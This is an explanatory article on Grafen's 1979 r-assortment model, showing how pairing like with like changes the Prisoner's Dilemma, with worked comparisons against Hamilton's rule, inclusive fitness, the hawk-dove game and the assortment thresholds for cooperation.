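# Grafen's r-assortment model: how pairing like with like changes the Prisoner's Dilemma

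## The Prisoner's Dilemma, natural selection and Hamilton's rule

The biologist Alan Grafen published the r-assortment model in 1979. It belongs to evolutionary game theory, the branch of biology that treats inherited behaviours as strategies in a game and measures payoffs in offspring. Most models of this kind pair each player with a random member of the population. In Grafen's model, a player meets someone using the same strategy with probability r, and a random member of the population the rest of the time. Biologists call this tendency of like to meet like assortment. If r is high enough, natural selection can favour cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even when the players meet only once and know nothing about each other.

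The model draws on two earlier bodies of work. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, worked out the conditions under which a gene for helping relatives will spread. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, gave biologists a way to analyse fights between animals as games.

### The game

Two players meet once, and each chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Four letters stand for the payoffs, shown here with their usual textbook values.

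| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator receives | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| A defector receives | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. A player gets more by defecting, whatever its partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Yet two players who defect get 1 each, less than the 3 each they would get if both cooperated.

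Some definitions add the condition 2R > T + S, which means that a pair earns most in total when both cooperate. The usual payoffs meet it, since 2R is 6 and T + S is 5. Garay, Varga and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations*, note that the condition is required only for the repeated game, so a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma need not meet it.

The simplest case is the donation game, in which a cooperator gives its partner a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself, and a defector does nothing. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* gives the example of two men who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. If both give blood, each gains b − c. If only one gives, he loses c and the other gains b. If neither gives, nothing changes. So R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. The cost and benefit of giving are the same whatever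 the partner does.

In much real cooperation, the effects of two individuals' actions don't simply add up. Two hunters may bring down an animal that neither could take alone, and two sentries may duplicate each other's work. Modellers allow for this with an extra payoff d, the synergy, which each cooperator receives when two cooperators meet. R becomes b − c + d and the other three payoffs stay the same. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, use this version of the game with d as a benefit of mutual cooperation, but d can also be negative mathematically.

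Every Prisoner's Dilemma fits this form. Subtracting P from all four payoffs keeps the differences between them and gives a donation game with c = P − S, b = T − P and d = R − S − T + P, as defined in *On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games*. The usual numbers give b = 4, c = 1 and d = −1, so the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma is not a plain donation game. Two cooperators each get only 2 more than two defectors would, rather than the 3 expected from cost and benefit alone.

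### Why cooperators vanish under random pairing

Evolutionary game theory does not require players to reason. An organism inherits its strategy, its payoff determines how many offspring it leaves, and the offspring inherit the strategy. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, note that the equations for this process also describe people who imitate whoever is doing well.

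Let x be the fraction of cooperators in a very large population, and suppose everyone meets a random partner. Any player then meets a cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x, so the average payoffs are

cooperators: xR + (1 − x)S

defectors: xT + (1 − x)P

The replicator equation is the rule that a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the population average. With two strategies it comes down to

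dx/dt = x(1 − x)[x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P)].

The term in square brackets is the cooperators' average payoff minus the defectors'. The factor x(1 − x) affects only the speed of change, which is slow when either strategy is rare and zero when one of them is gone.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, R is less than T and S is less than P, so the bracket is negative at every x. Cooperators therefore decline from any starting mixture until none are left. With the usual numbers, the bracket equals −(1 + x), and the payoffs are as follows.

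| Fraction of cooperators, x | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |

As cooperators disappear, the population's average payoff also falls, from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when nobody does. The equation allows this because a strategy's growth depends on how its current payoff compares with its rival's, and defectors always have the higher payoff.

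In the b, c and d notation, the bracket is −c + dx. Without synergy (d = 0), defectors do better than cooperators by exactly c, however many cooperators there are. If d is negative, the defectors' advantage grows as cooperators become more common, because cooperators then meet each other more often. If d is larger than c, cooperators do better once x exceeds c/d, but a game with d > c is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, because R is greater than T.

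All this assumes that the two types differ only in how they play. If cooperators also have a faster background growth rate, Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs can lead to a lasting mixture of the two, according to *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*. Assortment helps cooperators differently, by changing who meets whom while leaving the background rates equal.

### Stable strategies and the four possible outcomes

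Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know which strategies would hold their ground once they were common. Their answer was the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy such that, when most of the population uses it, no rare mutant strategy does better. For the formal definition, write E(I, J) for the payoff to strategy I when it meets strategy J. Then I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J, one of two conditions holds:

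- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so that the mutant does worse against the residents than they do against each other; or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

The second condition applies when a mutant does exactly as well as the residents. Such a mutant can become more common by chance, until mutants begin to meet one another. The residents then resist invasion only if they do better against a mutant than another mutant does. Bergstrom (2000), in *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games*, argues that this condition suits asexual populations whose members meet at random, and that games between sexually produced siblings need a different condition for ties.

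Maynard Smith and Price tested their idea on simulated animal fights. Hawk, a strategy that always uses dangerous tactics, averaged a payoff of −19.5 against another Hawk. Mouse, which never uses dangerous tactics and retreats at once from an opponent that does, averaged +19.5 against Hawk. A lone Mouse among Hawks therefore leaves more offspring than they do, so Hawk is not an ESS, even though it beats Mouse whenever the two meet.

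In the Prisoner's Dilemma defection is an ESS, because P is greater than S. Cooperation is not, because T is greater than R. The same two comparisons settle the fate of any game with two strategies, whatever the order of its payoffs. Comparing R with T shows whether a rare defector can invade a population of cooperators, and comparing S with P shows whether a rare cooperator can invade a population of defectors. Small changes to the usual numbers are enough to produce all four combinations. (R stays at 3 and P at 1 throughout.)

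| T | S | Comparisons | Outcome under random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | T > R, P > S | Defection takes over from any start |
| 5 | 2 | T > R, S > P | Stable mixture, one third cooperators |
| 2 | 0 | R > T, P > S | Two stable states, with the dividing line at one half |
| 2 | 2 | R > T, S > P | Cooperation takes over from any start |

When T is 5 and S is 2, each strategy does better than the other when it is rare, so neither pure strategy is an ESS. Cooperators increase when they make up less than one third of the population and decrease when they make up more, so the population settles at one third cooperators.

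When T is 2 and S is 0, each strategy does better when it is common, so both are ESSs. Cooperators take over if they start as more than half of the population and die out if they start as less than half. This matters for the origin of cooperation, because a few cooperators who appear among defectors will die out, even though a population of cooperators would be stable.

The balance point in both games comes from setting the bracket in the replicator equation to zero:

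x* = (P − S) / (R − S − T + P).

Traulsen and Hauert add the special case in which R equals T and S equals P. Selection then favours neither strategy at any x, and in an infinite population the mixture stays as it began. Assortment in Grafen's model changes the same two comparisons, so raising r can move a game from one row of the table to another.

### Hamilton's rule

Hamilton came to the problem from genetics. The mathematical theory of natural selection could explain why parents make sacrifices for their young, but not why an animal would give up offspring of its own to help a sister or a cousin. Hamilton observed that parenthood is not very special in this respect. If an animal carries a certain gene, the chance that a full sibling has inherited a copy is one half, the same as for a child.

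The model gives every animal one basic unit of fitness, then adds the effect of its own genes on itself and the effects of its neighbours' behaviour. Hamilton's central move was to book each effect to the animal that causes it, and to split the effect in two. Suppose an animal's help adds b offspring to a relative, and the relationship between them is r. A fraction r of the addition consists of copies of the helper's own genes. The remaining 1 − r consists of genes in the proportions that the population already has, so it makes the population bigger without tilting it towards one gene or another. Only rb affects the direction of selection. The cost c falls entirely on the helper's own genes. A gene for helping therefore spreads when

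rb > c.

Hamilton first set out the condition in a letter, *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior* (1963), as k > 1/r, where k is the ratio of the relative's gain to the helper's loss. Hamilton (1964) put the principle into words in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, writing that animals evolve to behave as though they valued a neighbour's fitness against their own in proportion to their relatedness. He used the name inclusive fitness for the total that such an animal would appear to maximise.

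The r in these papers is genealogical relatedness, the chance that two relatives share a given gene through a common ancestor. Without inbreeding, it is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose an act of help costs the helper one offspring and gives the recipient three more. The gene for helping spreads if the help goes to full siblings, because rb is 1.5 and exceeds the cost of 1, but declines if it goes to half siblings, because rb is only 0.75. In Hamilton's own example, an animal in the model would give up its life only to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight cousins.

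It is easy to count the benefit of helping siblings twice. An animal with a gene for helping siblings tends to have siblings that help it back, so they raise extra offspring thanks to it, and it raises extra offspring thanks to them. Wild and West show that for full siblings, each of these benefits is worth b/2. Only one of them should be counted, so the gene spreads when b/2 > c. Counting both gives a net gain of b − c, which wrongly implies that the gene spreads whenever b exceeds c.

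Hamilton regarded genealogical relatedness as a good approximation for use in his rule when selection is slow, but he could not say in general how large the error was when selection is fast. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, recounts how Hamilton replaced genealogical relatedness in 1970 with a statistical measure, the regression of the recipient's genes on the actor's. By 1975 Hamilton was treating kinship as only one of several ways in which helpers might direct help to others carrying the same gene. This view allows for assortment of any origin.

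Hamilton's original rule holds for the donation game even when the genetics are modelled explicitly. Garay and colleagues modelled full siblings who play the game with each other and inherit their strategies by Mendel's laws, and tracked every genotype through the generations. Cooperation is stable when b > 2c and defection is stable when b < 2c, as Hamilton's rule predicts with r = 1/2. The condition is the same whether the gene for cooperation is dominant, recessive or intermediate. The population never settles into a mixture of cooperators and defectors, and cooperation and defection are never both stable under the same conditions.

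That result depends on the donation game's simple arithmetic. Hamilton explicitly assumed that the size of an effect does not depend on the genes of the animal that receives it. Bergstrom restates this assumption in the language of games, which biologists did not yet have in 1964. Hamilton's cases are additive games, in which a player's fitness is a constant plus the benefits it receives minus the costs it incurs, and the benefit one relative gives cannot depend on what the other does.

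The usual Prisoner's Dilemma has a synergy of −1, which breaks that assumption, so b and c no longer have single values. Cooperating with a defector lowers the player's payoff by 1 (c) and raises the partner's by 4 (b), so the rule would require r above 1/4. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the player's payoff by 2, from 5 to 3, and raises the partner's by 3, so the rule would require r above 2/3. Full siblings have an r of 1/2, so by this reckoning they should help a sibling that defects and refuse to help one that cooperates.

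## 1979: Grafen's pairing rule and the payoff matrix it produces

Hamilton's original rule doesn't give a single answer for a game with synergy, such as the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma. Hamilton analyzed the game in a 1971 paper, *Selection of Selfish and Altruistic Behavior in Some Extreme Models*. Selfishness always does better when players meet at random, but he pointed out that the outcome is less certain when like tends to meet like. Once partners are alike enough, the payoffs within matched pairs must decide which strategy wins. In an appendix, he worked through several games in which players pair up exactly as they do in Grafen's model, according to Cooney, Allen and Veller's 2015 paper, *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process*. Hamilton also offered a shortcut for solving such games, and Grafen's paper grew out of a problem with that shortcut.

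### Adding a share of the partner's payoff

The shortcut is to add to each player's payoff a fraction r of its partner's payoff, where r is their relatedness, and then to compare the totals. Applied to all four entries, it produces the inclusive-fitness matrix:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | (1 + r)R | S + rT |
| Defector | T + rS | (1 + r)P |

Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, reproduces Hamilton's own example, a Prisoner's Dilemma between siblings with r = 1/2.

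| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's own payoff | 3 | 1 |
| Defector's own payoff | 4 | 2 |
| Cooperator's payoff plus half its partner's | 4½ | 3 |
| Defector's payoff plus half its partner's | 4½ | 3 |

The last two rows are identical, so siblings do equally well by cooperating or defecting. This is because the example is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, which makes rb equal to c. Skyrms confirmed the result by counting encounters. If a dominant gene for cooperation is rare, half of the siblings of cooperators also cooperate, so cooperators average 2 (halfway between 3 and 1). Defectors nearly always meet other defectors, so they also get 2.

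The totals of 3 and 4½ are still higher than the 2 that anyone really earns, because the shortcut counts some benefits twice. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, compare it with Hamilton's 1964 definition, which excludes from a player's own payoff whatever its partner's behaviour contributed and credits the player only with the part of the partner's payoff that it caused. The shortcut ignores both restrictions. In a donation game this doesn't change which strategy is better, because it raises both totals by b − rc when the partner cooperates and changes neither when the partner defects. Okasha and Martens prefer the shortcut for general use, because when payoffs are not additive it is unclear which part of a payoff the partner caused.

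In a 1978 review, *Optimality Theory in Evolution*, Maynard Smith raised the problem of fights between relatives and proposed that the method would work for games in general. Bergstrom reports his conjecture that a population would settle on the ESS of the inclusive-fitness matrix, whether or not the payoffs were additive.

Skyrms gives a simple case in which this goes wrong. In it, T in Hamilton's example rises from 4 to 7 and clones play the game, so r = 1. The inclusive-fitness matrix then has 6 for two cooperators, 4 for two defectors, and 8 for either player in a mixed pair. Each strategy appears to do better when it is rare, and the balance point is a population with two thirds cooperators. But if clones always meet their own type, there are no mixed pairs. Cooperators get 3 and defectors get 2, so cooperation takes over.

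Skyrms also questions the reasoning behind the individual entries. Suppose you cooperate and your brother defects. The shortcut adds half of his payoff to yours, presumably because he has an even chance of carrying your gene for cooperation. But if the gene is dominant, a brother who defects cannot be carrying it.

### Who meets whom

Grafen made the general objection to Maynard Smith's method in a three-page paper of 1979, *The Hawk-Dove Game Played Between Relatives*. The method changes the payoffs but then looks for an ESS as if players met at random. This fails because, in a phrase that Bergstrom quotes, "an individual is more likely to play against his own strategy" than he would be if meetings were random. Grafen instead kept the original payoffs and changed how likely each strategy was to meet itself.

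With probability r, a player is paired with someone using its own strategy. Otherwise it meets a random member of the population, who may also use that strategy. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, a cooperator's total chance of meeting another cooperator is therefore r + (1 − r)x, not just r. A defector can meet a cooperator only through random pairing, with probability (1 − r)x.

| | Meets a cooperator | Meets a defector |
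|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | r + (1 − r)x | (1 − r)(1 − x) |
| Defector | (1 − r)x | r + (1 − r)(1 − x) |

Suppose r is 1/4. When 10% of the population cooperates, a cooperator meets another cooperator 32.5% of the time, and a defector meets one 7.5% of the time. When 90% cooperates, the figures are 92.5% and 67.5%. The gap is 25 percentage points in both cases because a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator exceeds a defector's by r, whatever the proportion x of cooperators in the population.

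Okasha and Martens show that this gap is also the slope of a regression of the partner's type on a player's own type. It is therefore the statistical kind of relatedness that Hamilton adopted in 1970. This relatedness can range from −1, when opposites always meet, to 1, when only like types meet. Grafen's r is a probability and cannot be negative, so the rule covers random pairing and any tendency for like types to pair, but not a tendency for opposites to pair.

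The probabilities are also consistent with each other. Each mixed pair contains one cooperator and one defector, so equal numbers of cooperators and defectors must be in mixed pairs. Multiplying each strategy's share of the population by its chance of being in a mixed pair gives (1 − r)x(1 − x) for both. A rule that gave the two strategies different values of r would generally fail this check.

As Bergstrom reads Grafen's paper, the players are in effect clones, and those with higher payoffs make more copies of themselves. The paper does not model sexual inheritance, and it treats r as fixed while strategies spread.

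### From meetings to a new matrix

The average payoffs follow directly from the rule:

cooperators: rR + (1 − r)[xR + (1 − x)S]

defectors: rP + (1 − r)[xT + (1 − x)P]

The square brackets contain the averages under random pairing, and the terms in front of them come from the assorted meetings. These formulas are enough to follow the population, but a rearrangement makes them more useful. Since x and 1 − x add up to 1, the term rR is the same as xrR + (1 − x)rR. Splitting it in this way, doing the same with rP, and collecting everything multiplied by x or by 1 − x gives

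cooperators: xR + (1 − x)[rR + (1 − r)S]

defectors: x[rP + (1 − r)T] + (1 − x)P.

These are the averages that players would get under random pairing in a game with different payoffs. The new payoffs form the Grafen matrix:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | R | rR + (1 − r)S |
| Defector | rP + (1 − r)T | P |

Only the payoffs for mixed pairs have changed. The pairing rule is equivalent to giving every player a random partner and then replacing a fraction r of those partners with copies of the player. A cooperator whose random partner was a cooperator gets R either way. If the random partner was a defector, the cooperator gets R instead of S a fraction r of the time. The replacement also reduces a defector's gain from exploiting cooperators, since the defector gets P instead of T a fraction r of the time.

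When everyone in a population plays the same strategy, their payoff is therefore the same at every r. If all are defectors, each gets P, because every possible partner is also a defector. The inclusive-fitness matrix instead gives a payoff of (1 + r)P. Day and Taylor (1998) point to the same discrepancy in *Unifying Genetic and Game Theoretic Models of Kin Selection for Continuous Traits*. It matters in models that need the actual fitness of a uniform population as well as the direction of selection.

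With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and r = 1/4, a cooperator's entry against a defector rises from 0 to 0.75, and a defector's entry against a cooperator falls from 5 to 4. The entries for mutual cooperation and mutual defection stay at 3 and 1. The new matrix is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, so defection still takes over, but more slowly. The defectors' lead shrinks from 1 to 0.25 when cooperators are very rare, and from 2 to 1 when they are very common. A larger r can give cooperators the lead in one or both cases.

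Pairing in the new game is random, so the invasion comparisons and the replicator equation still apply, with the new payoffs replacing the old ones.

For the donation game, the entries are as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b − c | rb − c |
| Defector | (1 − r)b | 0 |

In both columns the cooperator's entry exceeds the defector's by rb − c, so cooperation spreads when rb > c. This is Hamilton's rule, derived from the pairing rule without family trees. The inclusive-fitness matrix has the same gap in both columns, so the two methods give the same answer for every donation game. Okasha and Martens describe the two matrices as shifted versions of each other. Subtracting r(b − c) from both inclusive-fitness entries for a cooperating partner gives Grafen's matrix.

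The two matrices no longer agree when synergy adds an extra payoff d. They then give values for the cooperators' advantage that differ by rd(1 − 2x). The difference is zero when half the population cooperates and largest when one strategy is rare, as a new strategy is when it starts to establish itself.

### Hawks and doves among relatives

Grafen's own example was the hawk-dove game, a simpler version of the animal fights that Maynard Smith and Price simulated. Two animals contest a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injured hawk loses C. A dove displays but retreats if attacked. Two hawks average (V − C)/2 each, a hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, and two doves average V/2 each. If C is greater than V, the payoffs rank T > R > S > P, with doves as the cooperators. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (Cooney, 2020) defines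 the game by this ranking. Under random pairing, the share of hawks settles at V/C.

Suppose first that each animal is always a hawk or always a dove. Setting the two average payoffs in the Grafen matrix equal gives a hawk share of

V/C − r/(1 − r),

or zero if that is negative. The inclusive-fitness matrix gives a different answer:

V(1 − r) / [C(1 + r)].

With V = 2, C = 4 and r = 1/4, the entries are as follows.

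| | Original payoff | Grafen matrix | Inclusive-fitness matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk meets hawk | −1 | −1 | −1.25 |
| Hawk meets dove | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Dove meets hawk | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Dove meets dove | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Hawk share at balance | 1/2 | 1/6 | 3/10 |

Counting encounters shows which share of hawks is correct. If 30% of the animals are hawks, a hawk meets another hawk 47.5% of the time and gets an average payoff of 0.575. A dove meets a hawk only 22.5% of the time and averages 0.775, so the share of hawks falls. It stops falling at one sixth, where both types average 0.875.

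The difference between the two answers grows as r rises. With the same V and C, hawks disappear under Grafen's pairing rule once r reaches 1/3. The inclusive-fitness matrix still gives a hawk share of 1/4 at that r, and the share stays above zero at every r below 1.

### Why mixed strategies give a different answer

Grafen then considered animals that inherit a probability of playing hawk, and found that the inclusive-fitness method "amazingly happens to give the correct answer". With the same numbers, the stable strategy is to play hawk 30% of the time.

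If 30% of animals are pure hawks, 30% of the assorted pairs are two hawks, which always fight. If every animal instead plays hawk 30% of the time, independently of its partner, both play hawk in only 9% of encounters. Assortment therefore lowers the payoff of pure hawks much more than that of animals that are only occasionally aggressive.

The algebra makes the difference exact. Let everyone play hawk with probability p, and introduce a rare mutant that does so with probability p + δ. Under Grafen's pairing rule, the mutant's advantage is

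½δ[(1 − r)V − (1 + r)Cp − rCδ].

The inclusive-fitness calculation gives the same expression without the final term, rCδ. That term arises because a mutant sometimes meets another mutant, so both players' behaviour changes at once. It hardly matters when δ is small, and both methods then find the same balance point, but it matters a great deal for a switch from pure dove to pure hawk, where δ is 1. Day and Taylor show that the two methods agree for small changes whenever payoffs vary smoothly.

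This also answers Skyrms's puzzle about the defecting brother. A partner's move reveals which strategy it inherited when strategies are pure, but a single move reveals almost nothing when two animals play hawk with slightly different probabilities. In that case, it does little harm to keep weighting the partner's payoff by r.

A population of pure hawks and pure doves can be invaded by animals that mix the two strategies. At the balance point of one sixth hawks, a rare mutant that plays hawk half the time gets an average payoff of 1, compared with 0.875 for the rest of the population. Grafen's answer for pure strategies therefore applies only where inheritance or physiology rules out mixing.

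### Personal fitness

Grafen blamed the earlier errors on the concept of fitness and recommended thinking about gene frequencies instead. Dawkins (1979), listing twelve common misunderstandings of kin selection, referred readers to Grafen for two subtler ones. Maynard Smith accepted the correction in a paper with W. G. S. Hines that same year, *Games Between Relatives*. They kept the language of fitness but gave Grafen's payoff a name, personal fitness. If E(I, J) is the payoff to strategy I against strategy J, the two measures are

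personal fitness: rE(I, I) + (1 − r)E(I, J)

inclusive fitness: E(I, J) + rE(J, I).

Bergstrom distinguishes personal fitness, which counts the help relatives give to an individual's own offspring, from inclusive fitness, which counts the help the individual gives to theirs. The term "personal fitness" can mislead, since Okasha and Martens use "personal payoffs" for the original, untransformed matrix. Day and Taylor regard Grafen's method as really a genetic model of asexual organisms, because it follows the success of a mutant gene directly.

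Hines and Maynard Smith also extended the analysis of mixed strategies to games with any finite number of pure strategies. Day and Taylor report that every ESS under Grafen's method is also an ESS of the inclusive-fitness matrix, but the reverse does not hold. Bergstrom states the implication in the opposite direction, but a Prisoner's Dilemma with positive synergy provides a counterexample. Let T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −2, with r = 0.6. In the inclusive-fitness matrix, a cooperator among defectors gets −0.2 and a defector gets 0, so defection looks stable. Under Grafen's rule, a rare cooperator meets another cooperator 60% of the time and averages 0.4, so it invades. A mutant that cooperates less than a third of the time would fail, so a test that considers only small changes in strategy would not detect that full cooperators can invade.

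For traits that vary by degree, the inclusive-fitness method can even make the worst strategy look like the best. Day and Taylor give an example in which an animal with altruism level x, meeting a partner with level y, receives −x + y(2 − y) + 2xy. With r = 1/4, both methods give x = 1/4 as the balance point. Any mutant more or less altruistic than this does worse under the inclusive-fitness calculation but better under Grafen's.

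## 1982: how much assortment cooperation needs

In 1982, Ilan Eshel and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza worked out how large r has to be for cooperation to succeed, in *Assortment of Encounters and Evolution of Cooperativeness*. Their model uses the same pairing rule as Grafen's. Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, restate its condition for the donation game as rb > c, which Grafen's matrix also gives. *Evolution of Cooperation* (2013) derives the same condition for players who each have many interactions, a share r of them with their own type. Average payoffs are the same as when each player has one interaction, so selection is too.

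Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza also proved a more general result about games in which two cooperators do better than two defectors (R > P) but a player gains by defecting against a cooperator (T > R). According to Cooney and colleagues, the result is that such games have two critical levels of assortment between 0 and 1. Above the higher level, cooperation is the only ESS. Below the lower level, defection is an ESS, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma it is the only one.

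The part about defection also requires P to be greater than S. If S is greater than P, as in the hawk-dove game, cooperators can invade a population of defectors even at r = 0, and always defecting is not an ESS at any r. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets all three conditions, and the Grafen matrix gives its two critical levels of r exactly.

### Invading and holding on

With the entries of the Grafen matrix in place of the original payoffs, the replicator equation becomes

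dx/dt = x(1 − x){x[R − T + r(T − P)] + (1 − x)[S − P + r(R − S)]}.

When almost everyone defects, x is close to 0 and only the second square bracket matters. Cooperators then increase if

r > (P − S)/(R − S).

A cooperator among defectors usually gets S, which is P − S less than the defectors get from each other. When assortment gives it a cooperating partner instead, it gets R − S more. The invasion threshold is the ratio of that loss to that gain, (P − S)/(R − S).

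When almost everyone cooperates, only the first square bracket matters, and cooperators can keep defectors out if

r > (T − R)/(T − P).

A defector among cooperators usually gets T, which is T − R more than the cooperators get. When assortment pairs it with another defector, it gets P instead, which is T − P less. The resistance threshold is the ratio of this gain to this loss, (T − R)/(T − P).

Both thresholds lie between 0 and 1 in every Prisoner's Dilemma, because R is greater than P. Some r below 1 is therefore always enough, though it may have to be very high. If T rises from 5 to 21 in the textbook game, the invasion threshold stays at 1/3 but the resistance threshold goes up from 1/2 to 9/10. Cooperators could still invade fairly easily, but they could take over the population only if nearly all encounters were between players of the same type.

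More assortment helps cooperators at every stage, not just when one type is rare. Cooney and colleagues show that their payoff advantage grows with r at the rate

(1 − x)(R − S) + x(T − P).

Increasing r raises cooperators' advantage over defectors if both types do better with a cooperating partner, as they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the textbook payoffs, an increase of 0.1 in r adds 0.3 to the advantage when cooperators are very rare and 0.4 when they are very common.

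The invasion threshold rests on a strong assumption. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert (2025), in *Positive and negative selective assortment*, point out that under this rule a player meets its own type with probability at least r, even when the population contains no players of that type. A single mutant has no others of its type to meet, so the threshold makes more sense for mutants that appear in small clusters, such as siblings who inherit the same new gene.

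### Between the two thresholds

Defection takes over when r is below both thresholds, and cooperation takes over when r is above both. In between, the outcome depends on which threshold is lower. The invasion threshold is lower if

(P − S)(T − P) < (T − R)(R − S).

Multiplying out and cancelling the term ST from both sides leaves

R² − P² < (T + S)(R − P),

and dividing by R − P gives

R + P < T + S.

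The last line compares two ways of pairing four players, two of each type. Like-with-like pairs earn 2(R + P) in total, and mixed pairs earn 2(T + S). The difference between R + P and T + S is the synergy d.

If R + P is less than T + S, cooperators can invade at a lower r than they need to keep defectors out. Between the thresholds, each type does better when it is rare, so the two coexist. If R + P is greater than T + S, a population of cooperators can keep defectors out at an r that is too low for rare cooperators to invade. Each type then does better when it is common, and whichever starts common enough wins. The balance point in both cases is

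x* = [P − S − r(R − S)] / [(1 − r)(R − S − T + P)].

The population moves towards this point when d is negative and away from it when d is positive. Okasha and Martens obtain the same four outcomes and the same balance point in terms of b, c and d. In their notation, the invasion threshold is c/(b + d) and the resistance threshold is (c − d)/b. Positive synergy therefore lowers both thresholds, and negative synergy raises them.

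If R + P equals T + S, there is no synergy and both thresholds equal c/b, as in Hamilton's rule, so there is no range between them. In a donation game with b = 4 and c = 1, the population switches from all defectors to all cooperators as r rises past 1/4. Selection favours neither type when r is exactly 1/4.

### A game in which the two types coexist

The textbook Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) has the same b and c as that donation game, but its synergy of −1 raises the invasion threshold to 1/3 and the resistance threshold to 1/2. The last two rows show the Grafen matrix for r = 0.4, which lies between the two thresholds.

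| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, original payoff | 3 | 0 |
| Defector, original payoff | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperator, r = 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Defector, r = 0.4 | 3.4 | 1 |

A cooperator's entry against a defector is now 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.2, which is more than the 1 that defectors get from each other, so cooperators can invade. A defector's entry against a cooperator is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4, which is still more than the 3 that cooperators get from each other, so cooperators can't take over completely. The payoffs now rank as in a hawk-dove game. The expression in curly brackets in the replicator equation is 0.2 − 0.6x, which is zero when one third of the population cooperates.

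Counting encounters confirms this. With one third cooperators, a cooperator meets another cooperator 60% of the time and averages a payoff of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. A defector meets a cooperator 20% of the time and also averages 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8.

The whole population therefore also averages 1.8, compared with 1 when everyone defects and 3 when everyone cooperates. Between the thresholds, this average rises steadily from 1 to 3 as r increases. Partial assortment thus gives the population part of the benefit of cooperation, whatever mixture it starts from.

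### A game in which the starting point matters

The payoffs T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0 also make a Prisoner's Dilemma, with b = 3, c = 2 and a synergy of +1. We can call it "the teamwork game", because it could describe a task that two cooperators do especially well together. The invasion threshold is 1/2 and the resistance threshold is 1/3, the reverse of those in the textbook game. Without the synergy, both would be 2/3. With r = 0.4 again, the matrices are as follows.

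| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, original payoff | 4 | 0 |
| Defector, original payoff | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperator, r = 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Defector, r = 0.4 | 3.8 | 2 |

Cooperating now gives a higher payoff than defecting against a cooperator (4 rather than 3.8), but still a lower one against a defector (1.6 rather than 2). The expression in curly brackets is −0.4 + 0.6x, so cooperators increase only if they make up more than two thirds of the population. If they start at 70%, they average 3.28 against the defectors' 3.26 and slowly take over. If they start at 60%, they average 3.04 against 3.08 and die out.

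The next table follows both games as r rises from 0 to 1.

| r | Textbook game | Teamwork game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | Defection takes over | Defection takes over |
| 0.35 | Stable mixture, 8% cooperators | Cooperation wins from above 92% |
| 0.40 | Stable mixture, 33% cooperators | Cooperation wins from above 67% |
| 0.45 | Stable mixture, 64% cooperators | Cooperation wins from above 36% |
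| 1/2 to 1 | Cooperation takes over | Cooperation takes over |

The games have the same outcomes at low and high r, but they differ in how cooperation changes as r changes over time. In the textbook game, the share of cooperators rises and falls with r, provided that a few players of each type are always present. In the teamwork game, the outcome also depends on past values of r. If everyone defects at first and r slowly increases, cooperation doesn't spread until r passes 1/2, and then it takes over. If r later falls, cooperation survives until r reaches 1/3. At an r of 0.4, one population could therefore cooperate while another with the same payoffs defects, and a biologist would have to know their histories to explain the difference.

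### Players that cooperate some of the time

So far, every player either always cooperates or always defects. Suppose instead that players inherit a probability of cooperating, as in Grafen's own treatment of mixed strategies. If everyone cooperates with probability q and a rare mutant does so with probability q + δ, the mutant's advantage under Grafen's pairing rule is

δ[rb − c + (1 + r)dq + rdδ].

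In the textbook game, this widens the middle range. Among players who always defect, a mutant that cooperates with probability δ has an advantage of δ(4r − 1 − rδ). A mutant that always cooperates (δ = 1) still needs r to exceed 1/3. One that cooperates only 10% of the time needs r to exceed about 0.26, and the threshold approaches 1/4 as δ approaches 0.

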